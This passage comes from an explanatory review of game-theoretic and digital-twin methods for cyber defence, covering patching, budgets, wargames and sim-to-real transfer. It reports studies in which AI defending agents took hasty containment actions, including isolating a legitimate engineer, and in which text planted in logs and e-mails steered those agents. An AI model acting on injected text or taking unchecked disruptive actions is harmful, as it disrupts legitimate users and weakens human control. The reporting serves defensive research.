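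They argue that the model would become faster than the solver in larger games. With 20 links there are 20 ways to place one decoy but 15,504 ways to place five, and the solver has to consider them all. The model's advantage would depend on it reading only a map of the network and naming only the placements it would use. The models they tested received a payoff for every combination of placement and path and had to give a probability for every placement, so their work would also grow with the number of combinations. Nobody has yet shown the speed gain in larger games.

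### Game solutions as advice to AI agents

A game solution can also guide an AI agent that chooses its own actions. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tried this in *Cybersecurity AI* (January 2026) with agents from Alias Robotics, the security company that employs most of the team. At regular intervals, a language model turns the agent's log into an attack graph. A program solves a game in which the attacker chooses a path through the graph and the defender chooses where to inspect. The agent then receives a short summary of the likely routes and weak points. Solving these small games took less than 5 milliseconds, while writing the summary with a language model took 10 to 46 seconds.

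In an exercise with no defender, the attacking agent succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts without advice, 3 of 15 with summaries from a fixed template, and 6 of 14 with summaries written by a language model. The difference between 2 of 15 and 6 of 14 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.11 on an exact test). Both kinds of summary drew on the same type of game solution, so much of any gain may come from how the summaries were written. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not test a language model that summarised the log without solving a game, which would have shown what the game theory added.

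Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also held two contests in which each team attacked the other while defending its own system. Teams in which only the defending agent received advice won more matches than they lost against teams without advice in both contests (57% to 29% and 25% to 15%, with the rest drawn). Teams in which only the attacking agent received advice lost more than they won in both. The researchers suspect that the advised attackers fixated on routes that had since closed. Each pairing had at most 25 matches, so these results are only suggestive.

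The same calculation shows an attacker the promising routes and a defender the places to watch. An attacker can run it using notes from the break-in, while a defender with an accurate twin can run it on the whole network, including machines the attacker hasn't found.

### When a person must approve

Human decisions usually take up most of the response time, as *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* notes, so removing them is tempting. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared the options in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 73 attacks over two days:

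| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| A language model acts when confident | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

The automatic policy was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks, because the model also dismissed alerts about real attacks. The policy took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against legitimate activity, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% still left 1.3 wrong actions out of 14. Canale drew the human delays from an assumed distribution, so the 28.7 minutes were not measured from real analysts.

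AI agents can also act too hastily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models on 40 simulated incidents each. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. They had looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. The attacker had also planted text in the logs and e-mails, and the most effective kind influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of incidents. An intruder could use such text to make a defending agent shut down healthy machines. These models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may be more cautious.

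A company can keep human control without having a person approve each action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions a machine may take without approval, and within what limits. Those actions must be reversible within a time the company can tolerate, and staff review them afterwards. All other actions either wait for approval or are unavailable to the machine. In the web shop, the automatic list could include isolating the two machines for up to 20 minutes, but not wiping the database server. The defender can test an action before adding it to the list by running it in the twin, undoing it and checking that the service comes back.

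*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) argues that human approval is still necessary when a response may interrupt legitimate services or the evidence is weak. Its system presents the evidence and a recommended action to an administrator, who accepts or rejects the action. The system records this decision separately from whether the action worked, because a firewall error can stop an approved action from taking effect. Without a separate record, staff could believe they had isolated a machine that the intruder was still using.

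## Deciding budgets, patching and network design in advance

A budget, a patching schedule or a network layout stays in place for months, so the defender has time to compare several options in full. Attackers also have time to study the defender's choice, as in a Stackelberg game, so the defender should judge each option by how attackers would respond to it. A defence can still work when attackers know about it. *Toward a Multi-Echelon Cyber Warfare Theory* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) cites the Tularosa Study, an experiment in which decoy machines slowed attackers and wasted their effort even when the attackers knew that decoys might be present.

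A defender can use the game and the twin together to choose an investment:

1. List the candidate investments, including doing nothing.
2. Solve the game as it would stand after each investment.
3. Run the solved strategies in the twin to find effects that the game left out.
4. Repeat the comparison under other plausible assumptions.
5. Prefer an option whose loss stays close to the best available under all of them.

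Suppose the company in the route game can afford one of three investments, all at the same price. Better general monitoring would raise the chance of catching an attack on the unwatched route from 20% to 40%. Moving data off the web server would cut the loss from a successful attack there from 10 to 7. Faster recovery from offline backups would cut the loss from any successful attack by 15%. The table shows the expected loss per attack after both sides have adjusted. The skilled intruder halves every detection rate, and the last column adds the forgotten supplier connection from the earlier example, which costs the company 5.6 per attack. (All these numbers are invented.)

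| Investment | Original assumptions | Skilled intruder | Forgotten connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.00 | 5.60 |
| Better general monitoring | 3.00 | 6.00 | 5.60 |
| Less data on the web server | 3.23 | 4.85 | 5.60 |
| Offline backups | 3.19 | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Monitoring is the best option under the original assumptions but adds nothing under the other two. Against the skilled intruder, the defender has to watch the web server all the time, and the attacker still prefers it, so better coverage of the workstation makes no difference. An option's regret is the gap between it and the best option in the same column. The backups' regret is never more than 0.25, while it reaches 0.84 for moving the data and 1.15 for monitoring, so the backups are the sensible choice unless the company is very sure of its numbers.

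The company can use the same table to work out the most it should pay for the backups. If one unit of loss is $100,000 and the company expects four attacks a year, the backups save between $225,000 and $360,000 a year, depending on the column.

### Which components to harden

A large company can't solve a game for every possible purchase, so it needs a shortlist. Farooq and Zhu borrow a method from reliability engineering. A minimal cut set is a smallest group of components whose joint failure lets the attack succeed. If component *v* falls with probability *r(v)*, and the failures are independent, the risk to the whole system is

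*R* = 1 − Π (1 − Π *r(v)*),

where the inner product runs over the components of one cut set and the outer product over all the cut sets. The formula overstates the risk if a component belongs to more than one set.

Suppose an attacker can reach the customer records by compromising both the web server (a 30% chance) and the login service (20%), or by compromising the backup supplier alone (5%). The risk is 1 − 0.94 × 0.95 = 10.7%. Perfectly securing either the web server or the login service would lower it by 5.7 percentage points, and securing the supplier would lower it by 4.7. Ranking the fixes by these reductions would put the web server and the login service at the top, but the company should buy only one of those two fixes, because once either component is secure, securing the other adds nothing.

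Farooq and Zhu also use the Birnbaum importance, which is the rise in the system's risk when one component goes from certainly secure to certainly compromised. It is 94 points for the supplier, 28.5 for the login service and 19 for the web server. If the 5% for the supplier is a guess, it is the number to check first, because each point of error in it changes the total by almost a point. Like a scripted analysis, the method keeps these probabilities fixed when the defence changes, so it is good for listing options but poor for choosing between them.

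### From the solved game to the twin

For the third step, Farooq and Zhu first solve the game, either for the worst case or for an equilibrium. They then fix both sides' actions from that solution and run the twin many times with random disturbances such as traffic surges and equipment failures. Because the attack is the same in every run, the defender can see which disturbances make it worse. If the results are unacceptable, the defender revises the defence and starts again.

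If the attack is held fixed and the twin shows that a failover takes ten minutes rather than the one minute assumed in the game, the simulated attacker will not exploit the delay, though a real intruder could. Farooq and Zhu call the resulting estimates conservative, but that is true only if the game already contained the attacker's best move. It is therefore worth searching for a new best response whenever the twin and the game differ noticeably.

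They measure each run by the system's performance *Q*, such as orders handled per minute. The shortfall at any moment is 1 − *Q*/*Q*max, where *Q*max is normal performance. Four measures summarise the outage. Suppose the same attack hits a web shop built in two different ways, and the twin records performance every ten minutes. On one shared network, orders run at 40%, 20%, 50%, 80% and finally 95% of normal. On a network divided into zones, they run at 70%, 65%, 65%, 70%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 90% and 100%. (These figures are invented too.)

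| Measure | How to calculate it | Shared network | Zoned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Sum of the shortfalls | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Deepest drop | Largest shortfall | 80% | 35% |
| Remaining deficit | Shortfall when recovery ends | 5% | 0% |
| Downtime | Time below a chosen minimum, here 60% | 30 minutes | None |

The total loss is the same, equivalent to 21.5 minutes with no orders. A shop that loses only sales might not care which design it has, but a hospital would much rather have the shallow, slow outage. The total also excludes any loss after recovery ends. If the shared network's last 5% stays missing for a month, the loss equals that of a complete 36-hour outage, about 100 times the total in the table.

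Averages over many runs can hide rare disasters, so Farooq and Zhu suggest also reporting the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. A design that loses 2 in every run has the same average loss as one that loses 1 in 95% of runs and 21 in the rest, but in the worst 5% of runs the first loses 2 and the second loses 21.

### Ordering patches

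Every few weeks, companies have to decide which software flaws to patch, because their staff don't have time to fix them all. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) models this decision as a game on a simulated network of office servers and industrial controllers. The attacker imitates the hacking group APT3 and moves through the stages of an intrusion. It doesn't know which flaws the defender has patched, and the defender has to infer how far the attacker has got.

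CyGATE's defender chooses in two stages. It ranks the machines by business value, position in the network and recent attacks, and raises the score of any that look compromised by half. It then ranks the flaws on the important machines by the ratio

(value of the machine × share of the value lost × probability of exploitation) / cost of the patch.

Software built around a language model searches threat reports and a database of 190,310 known flaws to keep the probabilities of exploitation current. Suppose a payroll server is worth $1,000,000, and a flaw that would destroy 60% of its value has a 10% chance of exploitation and costs $3,000 to patch. The expected loss is $60,000, or 20 times the cost of the patch. A flaw on a $50,000 test server that would destroy 90% of its value, with the same chance of exploitation and a $1,500 patch, has an expected loss of $4,500, or 3 times the cost of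 the patch. Ranking by severity alone would put the test server first, even though patching it prevents less expected loss per dollar.

Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of ordering patches over 100 simulated runs. They argue that the two-stage approach protects better than severity scores alone. But after subtracting the cost of patching, a simple rule based on business value scored slightly higher than CyGATE, with 168,505 against 168,244. The gap is less than 0.2%, which suggests that CyGATE's added complexity made no difference. Its simulated attacker earns the business value of whatever it compromises, which may explain the result, since protecting the most valuable machines is then close to the best strategy. A harder test would use an attacker with a different goal, such as reading one engineer's e-mail.

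The probability of exploitation raises another problem, because past attackers were responding to past patching. Jiang and colleagues examine this in a later version of the paper, retitled *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2026). In each simulated case, an attacker decides which of eight flaws to develop exploits for, and each exploit takes resources to develop. The "evidence-first" patching rule gives priority to flaws that a public catalogue lists as exploited, while "score-first" follows the score published with each flaw. The study ranks the rules once by replaying the attacks that the old patching policy provoked, and once by letting the attacker respond to each new rule.

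When exploits had a moderate cost, evidence-first did better in replay by 3.0% of the loss under the old policy. Once the attacker responded, score-first was better by 4.7%. Attackers developed 3.19 exploits per case when they expected score-first, compared with 3.68 under evidence-first, and replay can't account for exploits that attackers choose not to write. A rule that ranked flaws only by their predicted chance of exploitation beat score-first by 2.6% in replay but lost to it by 11.9% in the full game. Multiplying the prediction by the published score turned that loss into a gain of 1.1%.

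The two evaluations ranked evidence-first and score-first differently at only 3 of the 21 exploit costs tested. The attacker's response also depends on how many organisations adopt a rule. In the middling-cost case, the ranking flipped once the attacker believed about 43% had switched. A small company whose choice goes unnoticed can therefore rank its own options by replay, unless an intruder is targeting it in particular, but a software maker setting a default or a government issuing a directive to all its agencies can't. The costs and scores are synthetic, so 43% is not a reliable figure for planning.

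### Budgets at several levels of command

Governments also have to divide money among agencies and kinds of operation before anyone chooses a patch. Yang and Zhu describe cyber conflict as a stack of games, each of which sets the terms for the one below:

| Level | What the players decide | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Alliances, total budget, and the weight of each goal | Coalition game, about how allies share the benefits of cooperation |
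| Strategic | How to divide the budget among operations | Similar to a Colonel Blotto game |
| Operational | What to do in each phase of a campaign | Game over many steps with hidden information |
| Tactical | Which sequence of short moves to make | Game in which both sides can lose |
| Technical | Which tools to develop | Sets the costs and available moves at every other level |

Results at lower levels also affect higher ones. A cheaper decoy at the technical level changes which tactics are worthwhile, which alters the value of an operation and perhaps its budget. Yang and Zhu define a "warfare equilibrium" as a set of choices that is consistent in both directions, so that no level needs readjusting. There may be several such sets, in which case the definition alone does not determine which one to expect.

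In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides spread limited forces over several battlefields without seeing each other's choice. Suppose a country has response teams to defend a power grid, worth 2, and a port, worth 1. The attacker has two teams and takes a site by sending more teams there than the defender has. If both sides play their equilibrium strategies, the expected loss is:

| Defending teams | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
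|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 |

The third team reduces the loss by only 0.19, but the fourth reduces it by 0.67, because the defender can then match the attacker at both sites. A finance ministry that judged the programme by the third team's results would stop there, one team short of complete protection. Yang and Zhu note more generally that more resources do not necessarily bring a proportionate advantage. They also cite Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow everyone down. A new defensive layer can have a similar effect if it adds complexity or pushes attackers towards a weaker point.

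Yang and Zhu apply the framework to RedCyber, a synthetic conflict between China and Taiwan. A synthetic case can show whether the levels fit together and expose a missing link, such as a tactic that no budget covers. Changing one input at a time also shows which assumption most affects the outcome. But the modellers chose both governments' aims, resources and available moves, and there is no record of the conflict to compare with the result. So RedCyber is not evidence of what either government would do or how likely such a conflict is.

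### People at the table

Governments have long explored these questions with human players. The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a wargame about when the US Department of Defense should get involved in a cyberattack. Attacks on civilian nuclear power and on sectors closely linked to the rest of the economy were the most likely to become national security incidents. The report advised the government to concentrate its resources on such sectors, including energy. More recent games are closer to experiments. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players to test three hypotheses about how new technologies affect the risk of nuclear war.

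Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, study a question that field data can hardly answer. If a country threatens retaliation and no attack comes, the threat may have worked, or nobody may have planned an attack. Cyberattacks are also often hidden, and demonstrating a cyber weapon to make a threat credible lets the other side patch against it. Their game, Tantalus, has three players who lead imaginary countries. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), the players build up mining, infrastructure and manufacturing, and may spy on each other or use conventional, cyber or nuclear force. A game lasts between 12 and 18 rounds, chosen at random, so nobody can save an attack for the last round to avoid retaliation.

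In each round, players plan an action, exchange threats, may revise the plan if a threat bears on it, and then carry it out. A planned attack that a player withdraws after a threat is a visible case of deterrence. Booth and Reddie collected such decisions from 394 games with 1,090 players. The game lets players revise only after a relevant threat, so some withdrawals may be second thoughts that any pause would have produced. Booth and Reddie raise a larger doubt about whether real policymakers would behave like players in an imaginary country.

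A solved game has to assume how people will interpret a threat, which Tantalus measures. Suppose an attacker gains 5 from an attack and loses 20 if the target retaliates. In a solved game, the attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 25%. This calculation doesn't show what a worried official would actually believe after reading the threat, or whether the official would take it as a bluff or an insult. People at a table can also propose moves that nobody listed in advance.

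Changing one assumption in a human wargame means recruiting new players, whereas a solved game can be rerun by computer. Jiang and colleagues ran 1,600 simulated cases for one comparison of patching rules. Human players also overlook good moves, so a plan that survives a wargame may still have an obvious weakness that a best-response search would find in minutes. According to an Atlantic Council brief, cyber wargames have further problems because the field changes quickly and people's knowledge of cyber weapons varies. Realistic scenarios are hard to write, the data are hard to use, and participants may interpret the same event differently. A planner could first run a human game to learn the attacker's habits and find unexpected moves, then solve a larger game that includes them.

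### Rankings and rough payoffs

The main objection to solving games at the national level is that nobody can measure the payoffs. A company can price an hour of lost sales, but a foreign spy in a ministry's e-mail or a diplomatic crisis has no market price. Putting numbers on them may only make a minister's prejudices look precise.

Modellers can reply that a decision needs a ranking of options, and that a ranking may survive payoffs that are badly wrong. The route game gives some support. When the defender divides the watching time between the two routes, the equilibrium loss is

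(10 × 6) / (10 + 6) × (0.2 + 0.8) = 3.75,

where the last bracket adds the chances of getting through on the watched and unwatched routes. Better monitoring lowers that bracket from 1.0 to 0.8, a saving of 20% whatever the two machines are worth, and the backups save 15%. With the workstation's loss fixed at 6, monitoring beats the backups for any web-server loss from about 1.9 to 19.5. The detection rate matters far more. If the new monitoring caught 35% of attacks on the unwatched route instead of 40%, its advantage would disappear.

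The reply fails when the options protect different things. If a successful workstation attack caused a loss of 20 instead of 6, moving data off the web server would become the best of the three investments, with a loss of 5.19 compared with 5.33 for monitoring and 5.67 for the backups. Moving the data doesn't protect the workstation directly, but it lets the defender watch the workstation more. Rankings can also depend on the attacker's costs. In Jiang and colleagues' full game, score-first did better than evidence-first at the medium exploit cost but worse when exploits cost about 70% more.

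National choices are often of this second kind, such as whether to prioritise preventing blackouts or catching spies. The modeller can then report the exchange rate between the two harms at which the ranking changes. For example, the spy-catching programme might be better only if one undetected spy does more harm than 40 hours of blackout. Ministers still have to judge whether it does, but they don't need an exact value for either harm.

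## Checking results against real networks

In his thesis, Hammar reviewed about two decades of research on security games and found that nearly all of it consists of simulation studies, so nobody knows how well the computed strategies would work on networks in daily use. He tested his own strategies in an emulation, and Le and Stadler did the same with those they trained for the water-tank plant. Both sets of strategies performed reasonably well there, but an emulation is still a copy of a real system, with scripted users and attackers.

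The neighbouring field of reinforcement learning for security has similar problems. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 common methodological mistakes and found an average of 5.8 per paper. In 23 of the papers, at least part of the model broke its own mathematical assumptions or misrepresented the security problem. The sample leaves out purely game-theoretic studies, so these figures may not apply to them.

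### An unfaithful copy and a badly posed task

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a strategy's performance in a simulator and on a real network. Hicks and colleagues divide it into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the virtual copy and the real network, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning the defence problem into observations, actions, time steps and payoffs, and it would remain even if the copy were perfect.

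*An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes a copy of a hospital's networks and its virtualisation gap. The copy leaves out the exact timing of industrial controllers, sensor noise, the physics of the equipment and quirks in manufacturers' firmware. These omissions matter little when studying how an intruder moves from the office network to the equipment, but they could ruin a test of an attack that depends on timing. McFadden and colleagues give an example of the modelling gap, in which a defender with badly chosen payoffs learns to lock every account. This scores well, and the defender would do the same on a perfect copy because the fault is in the payoffs.

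If a strategy scores lower in the emulation than in the simulator, the simulator is probably unfaithful, and the operator should measure again. If the score holds up but the strategy stops staff from working, the payoffs are wrong, and more measurements won't fix them.

### Trained defenders in a cyber range

The largest transfer test so far took place in a cyber range, a closed network of virtual machines built for exercises. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator for two million steps, varying the attacker, its entry point and the network's layout. They then tested the defenders on a 37-machine network run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, in 134 two-hour episodes.

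An automated tool attacked the network in one of two ways. The "Guided" attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, while the "Exploratory" one chose its targets more randomly. In about half of the conditions, simulated staff sent e-mails, opened files and logged in remotely. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network or wait. At every step, each compromised machine added a penalty, as did each machine the defender had taken out of service.

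Nyberg and colleagues trained one defender on perfect alerts and another on alerts with 1% false alarms and 1% misses. They compared both with a simple rule that acts on every alert, with no defence at all, and with five people who had experience of reading logs. The average costs with simulated staff present were:

| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |
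| Trained on noisy alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |

The defender trained on perfect alerts cut the cost of compromised machines from 10,875 to 1,815 against the Exploratory attacker, but it took so many machines out of service that its total cost was the highest of all. Of the automated defenders that acted, the one trained on noisy alerts did best. A 1% error rate in the simulator was enough to make that difference, even though the real network's false-alarm rate was 1.7% without staff and 3.3% with them. Training at the measured rate might work even better.

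Against the Guided attacker, every automated defender did worse than no defence. Human defenders only matched no defence, but only three people played against that attacker and two against the Exploratory attacker. The noisy-alert defender did better than no defence against the Exploratory attacker, but this result is also uncertain because its costs varied enormously between episodes and each automated defender played only about seven or eight episodes per condition. Nyberg and colleagues consider the approach far from practical, mainly because it is very sensitive to false alarms.

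A British defence research programme also tried to move a defender from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a system with virtual machines and physical hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, the transfer had some success but took a great deal of engineering.

### Attack agents and the 66% figure

Du and Kiekintveld (2026) argue in *FOE-Dreamer* against training defenders in simulators and cite a 66% success rate for strategies moved from simulation to emulation. The figure comes from tests of attackers, not defenders, by Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) in *CybORG*. They trained 21 attack agents in a simulated network of three machines, one of them the attacker's own, and ran each agent ten times in an emulation of the same network. The agents reached their goal in 139 of the 210 runs.

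Almost half of the agents succeeded every time, but four never did. Without those four, the average success rate was 82%. Standen and colleagues traced one failure to an agent that never learned to route its attack around the firewall, probably because it had relied on a detail of the simulator's observations that the emulation lacked. They also stopped training an agent the first time it reached the goal within ten moves, so some agents may have been unreliable even in the simulator. The network had no defender, so the test didn't measure how well defensive strategies transfer.

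Attack agents still matter to a defender, because a simulated attacker that fails for the wrong reasons makes any defence look good. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attackers in one simulator, CyberWheel, and moved them to two others without retraining. Simulators describe machines and actions differently, so Saika and colleagues wrote a translation based on the usual stages of an attack. They then added a neural network that learns to make observations from two simulators look alike. The table shows how often the attackers won:

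| Version of the attacker | CyberWheel | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | – |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translation and learned alignment | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

An attacker that won 99.1% of its attempts in CyberWheel, where it was trained, won less than half in NetSecGame and none in CyberBattleSim. In CyberBattleSim it took over no machines, while random moves took over an average of 2.6 of the eight needed. Saika and colleagues report that the learned alignment reduced the gap between CyberWheel and NetSecGame by 70%, but the gap shrank because the attacker did worse in CyberWheel, not because it did better in NetSecGame. The alignment clearly helped in CyberBattleSim, where it raised the win rate from zero to 100%, although that result comes from 20 attempts on a single network layout.

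Saika and colleagues have left full tests in an emulation for later. So far they have compared only the mix of action types. This mix was closer to that of an attacker native to the target environment after the transfer, but similar actions may not lead to similar success. *NASimEmu* (2023) ran a simulator-trained attacker in an emulation of ten machines, where it broke into hosts and reached parts of the network behind a firewall, but this was a demonstration and gives no success rate.

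### Learning without a separate simulator

Du and Kiekintveld avoid the transfer by letting the defender learn on the emulated network itself. Their testbed has eight machines with real software and simulated staff. Every five seconds, the defender can isolate or reboot a machine, watch it more closely, set up a decoy or wait. It learns its own model of the network from what it observes, and practises inside that model between episodes on the testbed. The model separates the effects of the defender's actions from those of ordinary users, and a separate part predicts the attacker's next move.

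Eight copies of the network ran in parallel for three days. At 500 seconds per episode, that allows at most about 4,100 episodes, or some 415,000 steps, compared with the five million that Le and Stadler used in their simulator. The average losses over five training runs were:

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Same method without the separate user and attacker models | 78 | 58 |
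| Best standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| None | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer learned much more than the standard methods did from the same three days on the live testbed. Du and Kiekintveld did not test a defender trained in a simulator, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they gained by doing without one. FOE-Dreamer also learned from records of the attacker's true moves, which the standard methods did not have and which no company would have for a real intruder. The defender faced the same two scripted attackers in training and testing. Du and Kiekintveld call the testbed an "operational network", but say that they mean an emulation and that a test on a production network is future work.

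### Signs of failure

A strategy that exploits a quirk of the simulator is usually easy to spot because it scores very high and behaves oddly. Hicks and colleagues therefore advise checking which machines were compromised, how often, and where the defender acted, as well as the average payoff. A quirk of an emulation is harder to spot. In Du and Kiekintveld's testbed, isolating a machine takes less than a second and rebooting it takes two to six seconds, so the defender learned to isolate when the choice was otherwise equal. That preference could be a mistake on a network where isolation requires a slow firewall change.

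Ordinary changes to software can also make an attack detector unreliable. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, trained a detector on traffic from an emulated company network. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.88 on traffic like that used in training. It was 0.82 when pauses between actions became more realistic and 0.83 when the recording was longer. The score fell to 0.27 when the browsers began trying to send usage data to an outside service whose address the network's name server couldn't resolve. The failed lookups made up about 216,000 of 238,000 connections. A game that still used the alert probabilities from before this change would be wrong.

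A copy of a network with too few users, or with users who are too orderly, makes a defender that reacts to everything look better than it is. When Nyberg and colleagues added simulated staff to their test against the Guided attacker, the cost of the defender trained on noisy alerts rose from 3,214 to 5,812, mostly because it responded to false alarms. At first the simulated staff also switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. Nyberg and colleagues disabled this behavior, which made the experiment easier to run but probably less realistic, since real employees will turn on a computer they find off.

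The attacker may also be weaker than researchers think. A fault in Nyberg and colleagues' attack tool kept it from working properly for several rounds, and they attributed its poor results to good defence. They found the fault only when doing nothing to defend the network scored very well. After that, they began each day by attacking the undefended network to check that the tool worked.

Other faults hid the attack from the defender. The first version of the isolation command also cut the isolated machine's link to the monitoring system. Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the software treated them as successful. By mistake, the machine where the attacker started had no monitoring program throughout the evaluation.

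### Accepting or rejecting the advice

A company can test the strategy a twin recommends in stages, starting with the cheapest, and should decide beforehand which results would make it reject the strategy. At every stage, it should compare the strategy with no defence and with a simple rule, because a strategy that can't beat both isn't worth installing.

Farooq and Zhu suggest running the twin with the same defence as the live network, so that a different defence can't explain a mismatch. Suppose that, without an intrusion, alert readings are high in 5% of periods in the twin, as in the earlier invented table, but in 10% on the live network. If intrusions still produce a high reading in 25% of periods, a high reading is only 2.5 times as likely during an intrusion as without one, rather than 5 times. Three high readings in a row should then raise the defender's belief that there is an intrusion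 from 1% to 14%, but the twin's model raises it to 56%. A defender who isolates a server when this belief passes one third would therefore isolate one that is probably healthy.

The company can also run the strategy on live alerts for a few weeks, recording the actions it would take without carrying them out. This measures how many false alarms real staff cause, which no emulation can do. But if the live alerts match the simulation, that checks only its model of normal operation, and the probabilities for intrusions remain untested. If an intruder is already inside the network, the comparison also counts the intruder's traffic as normal.

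**Replaying past incidents.** The operator runs each recorded attack in the digital twin, checks whether it leaves the traces found in the old logs, and sees whether the defence strategy would have responded in time. The operator must not have used these incidents to build the model. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), for instance, generates a simulator from recordings made in an emulation, and such a simulator should reproduce those recordings even if it is wrong about everything else. Replay also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Past attackers were responding to past defences, which is why replay ranked some patching rules wrongly in Jiang and colleagues' study.

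**Holding out attack types.** In the earlier test, which leaves out one known kind of attack at a time, the operator should also leave out that attack's alerts when fitting the model. Nyberg and colleagues did not run such a test. They decided which alerts counted as signs of an attack after watching the same tool attack the same network for a week, and they acknowledge the bias. A strategy that passes can cope with attacks somewhat like those it knows. But attack types from one tool or catalogue may have a lot in common, and a new attacker may share none of it.

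Checks should vary the payoffs and the attacker, because both can change whether a defence is worthwhile. In Nyberg and colleagues' table, the defender trained on noisy alerts has an average loss 2,278 lower than no defence against the Exploratory attacker, but 2,929 higher against the Guided one. On those averages, a company should use the trained defender only if it thinks the chance of an Exploratory attacker is above 56%. If it expects the Guided attacker, the penalty for compromised machines would have to be about 3.4 times as large before the trained defender was worthwhile. The operator should also train a new attacker against the finished strategy, since neither of these two adapts.

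Advice that holds under all these changes may still be wrong, because every variant runs on the same simulator. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), a review of digital twins outside security, warns that several checks can all miss the same error if they share a biased simulation. It recommends calibrating against independent physical measurements. For a network, these could be the time a real server takes to restart, or the share of real isolation commands that fail.

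Skilled testers, known as a red team, can try to beat the defence strategy in the emulation and then, within agreed limits, on the live network. They may use moves that the model doesn't contain. These exercises are expensive, so few are run. Even if the defence holds in ten independent exercises, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, since a defence that fails that often would pass all ten about one time in twenty. Testers also get only days or weeks, far less than the years available to a group like Volt Typhoon.

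**Setting a date for refitting.** The right interval depends on how quickly the measurements go out of date. In the route game, suppose the chance that close watching catches an attack falls by one percentage point a month. Each lost point adds 0.033 to the expected loss per attack if the defender keeps the old mixture of routes. At $100,000 per unit of loss and four attacks a year, that is about $1,100 a month for each point. Over *T* months the extra loss adds up to roughly $556 × *T*². If a refit costs $20,000, the average monthly cost is

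20,000 / *T* + 556*T*,

which is smallest when *T* is 6. The company should therefore refit every six months, and sooner if the alert comparison fails or a major software update arrives. Refitting corrects only the numbers already in the model, so the operator should use the same date to look for new machines, suppliers and ways in that the model lacks.
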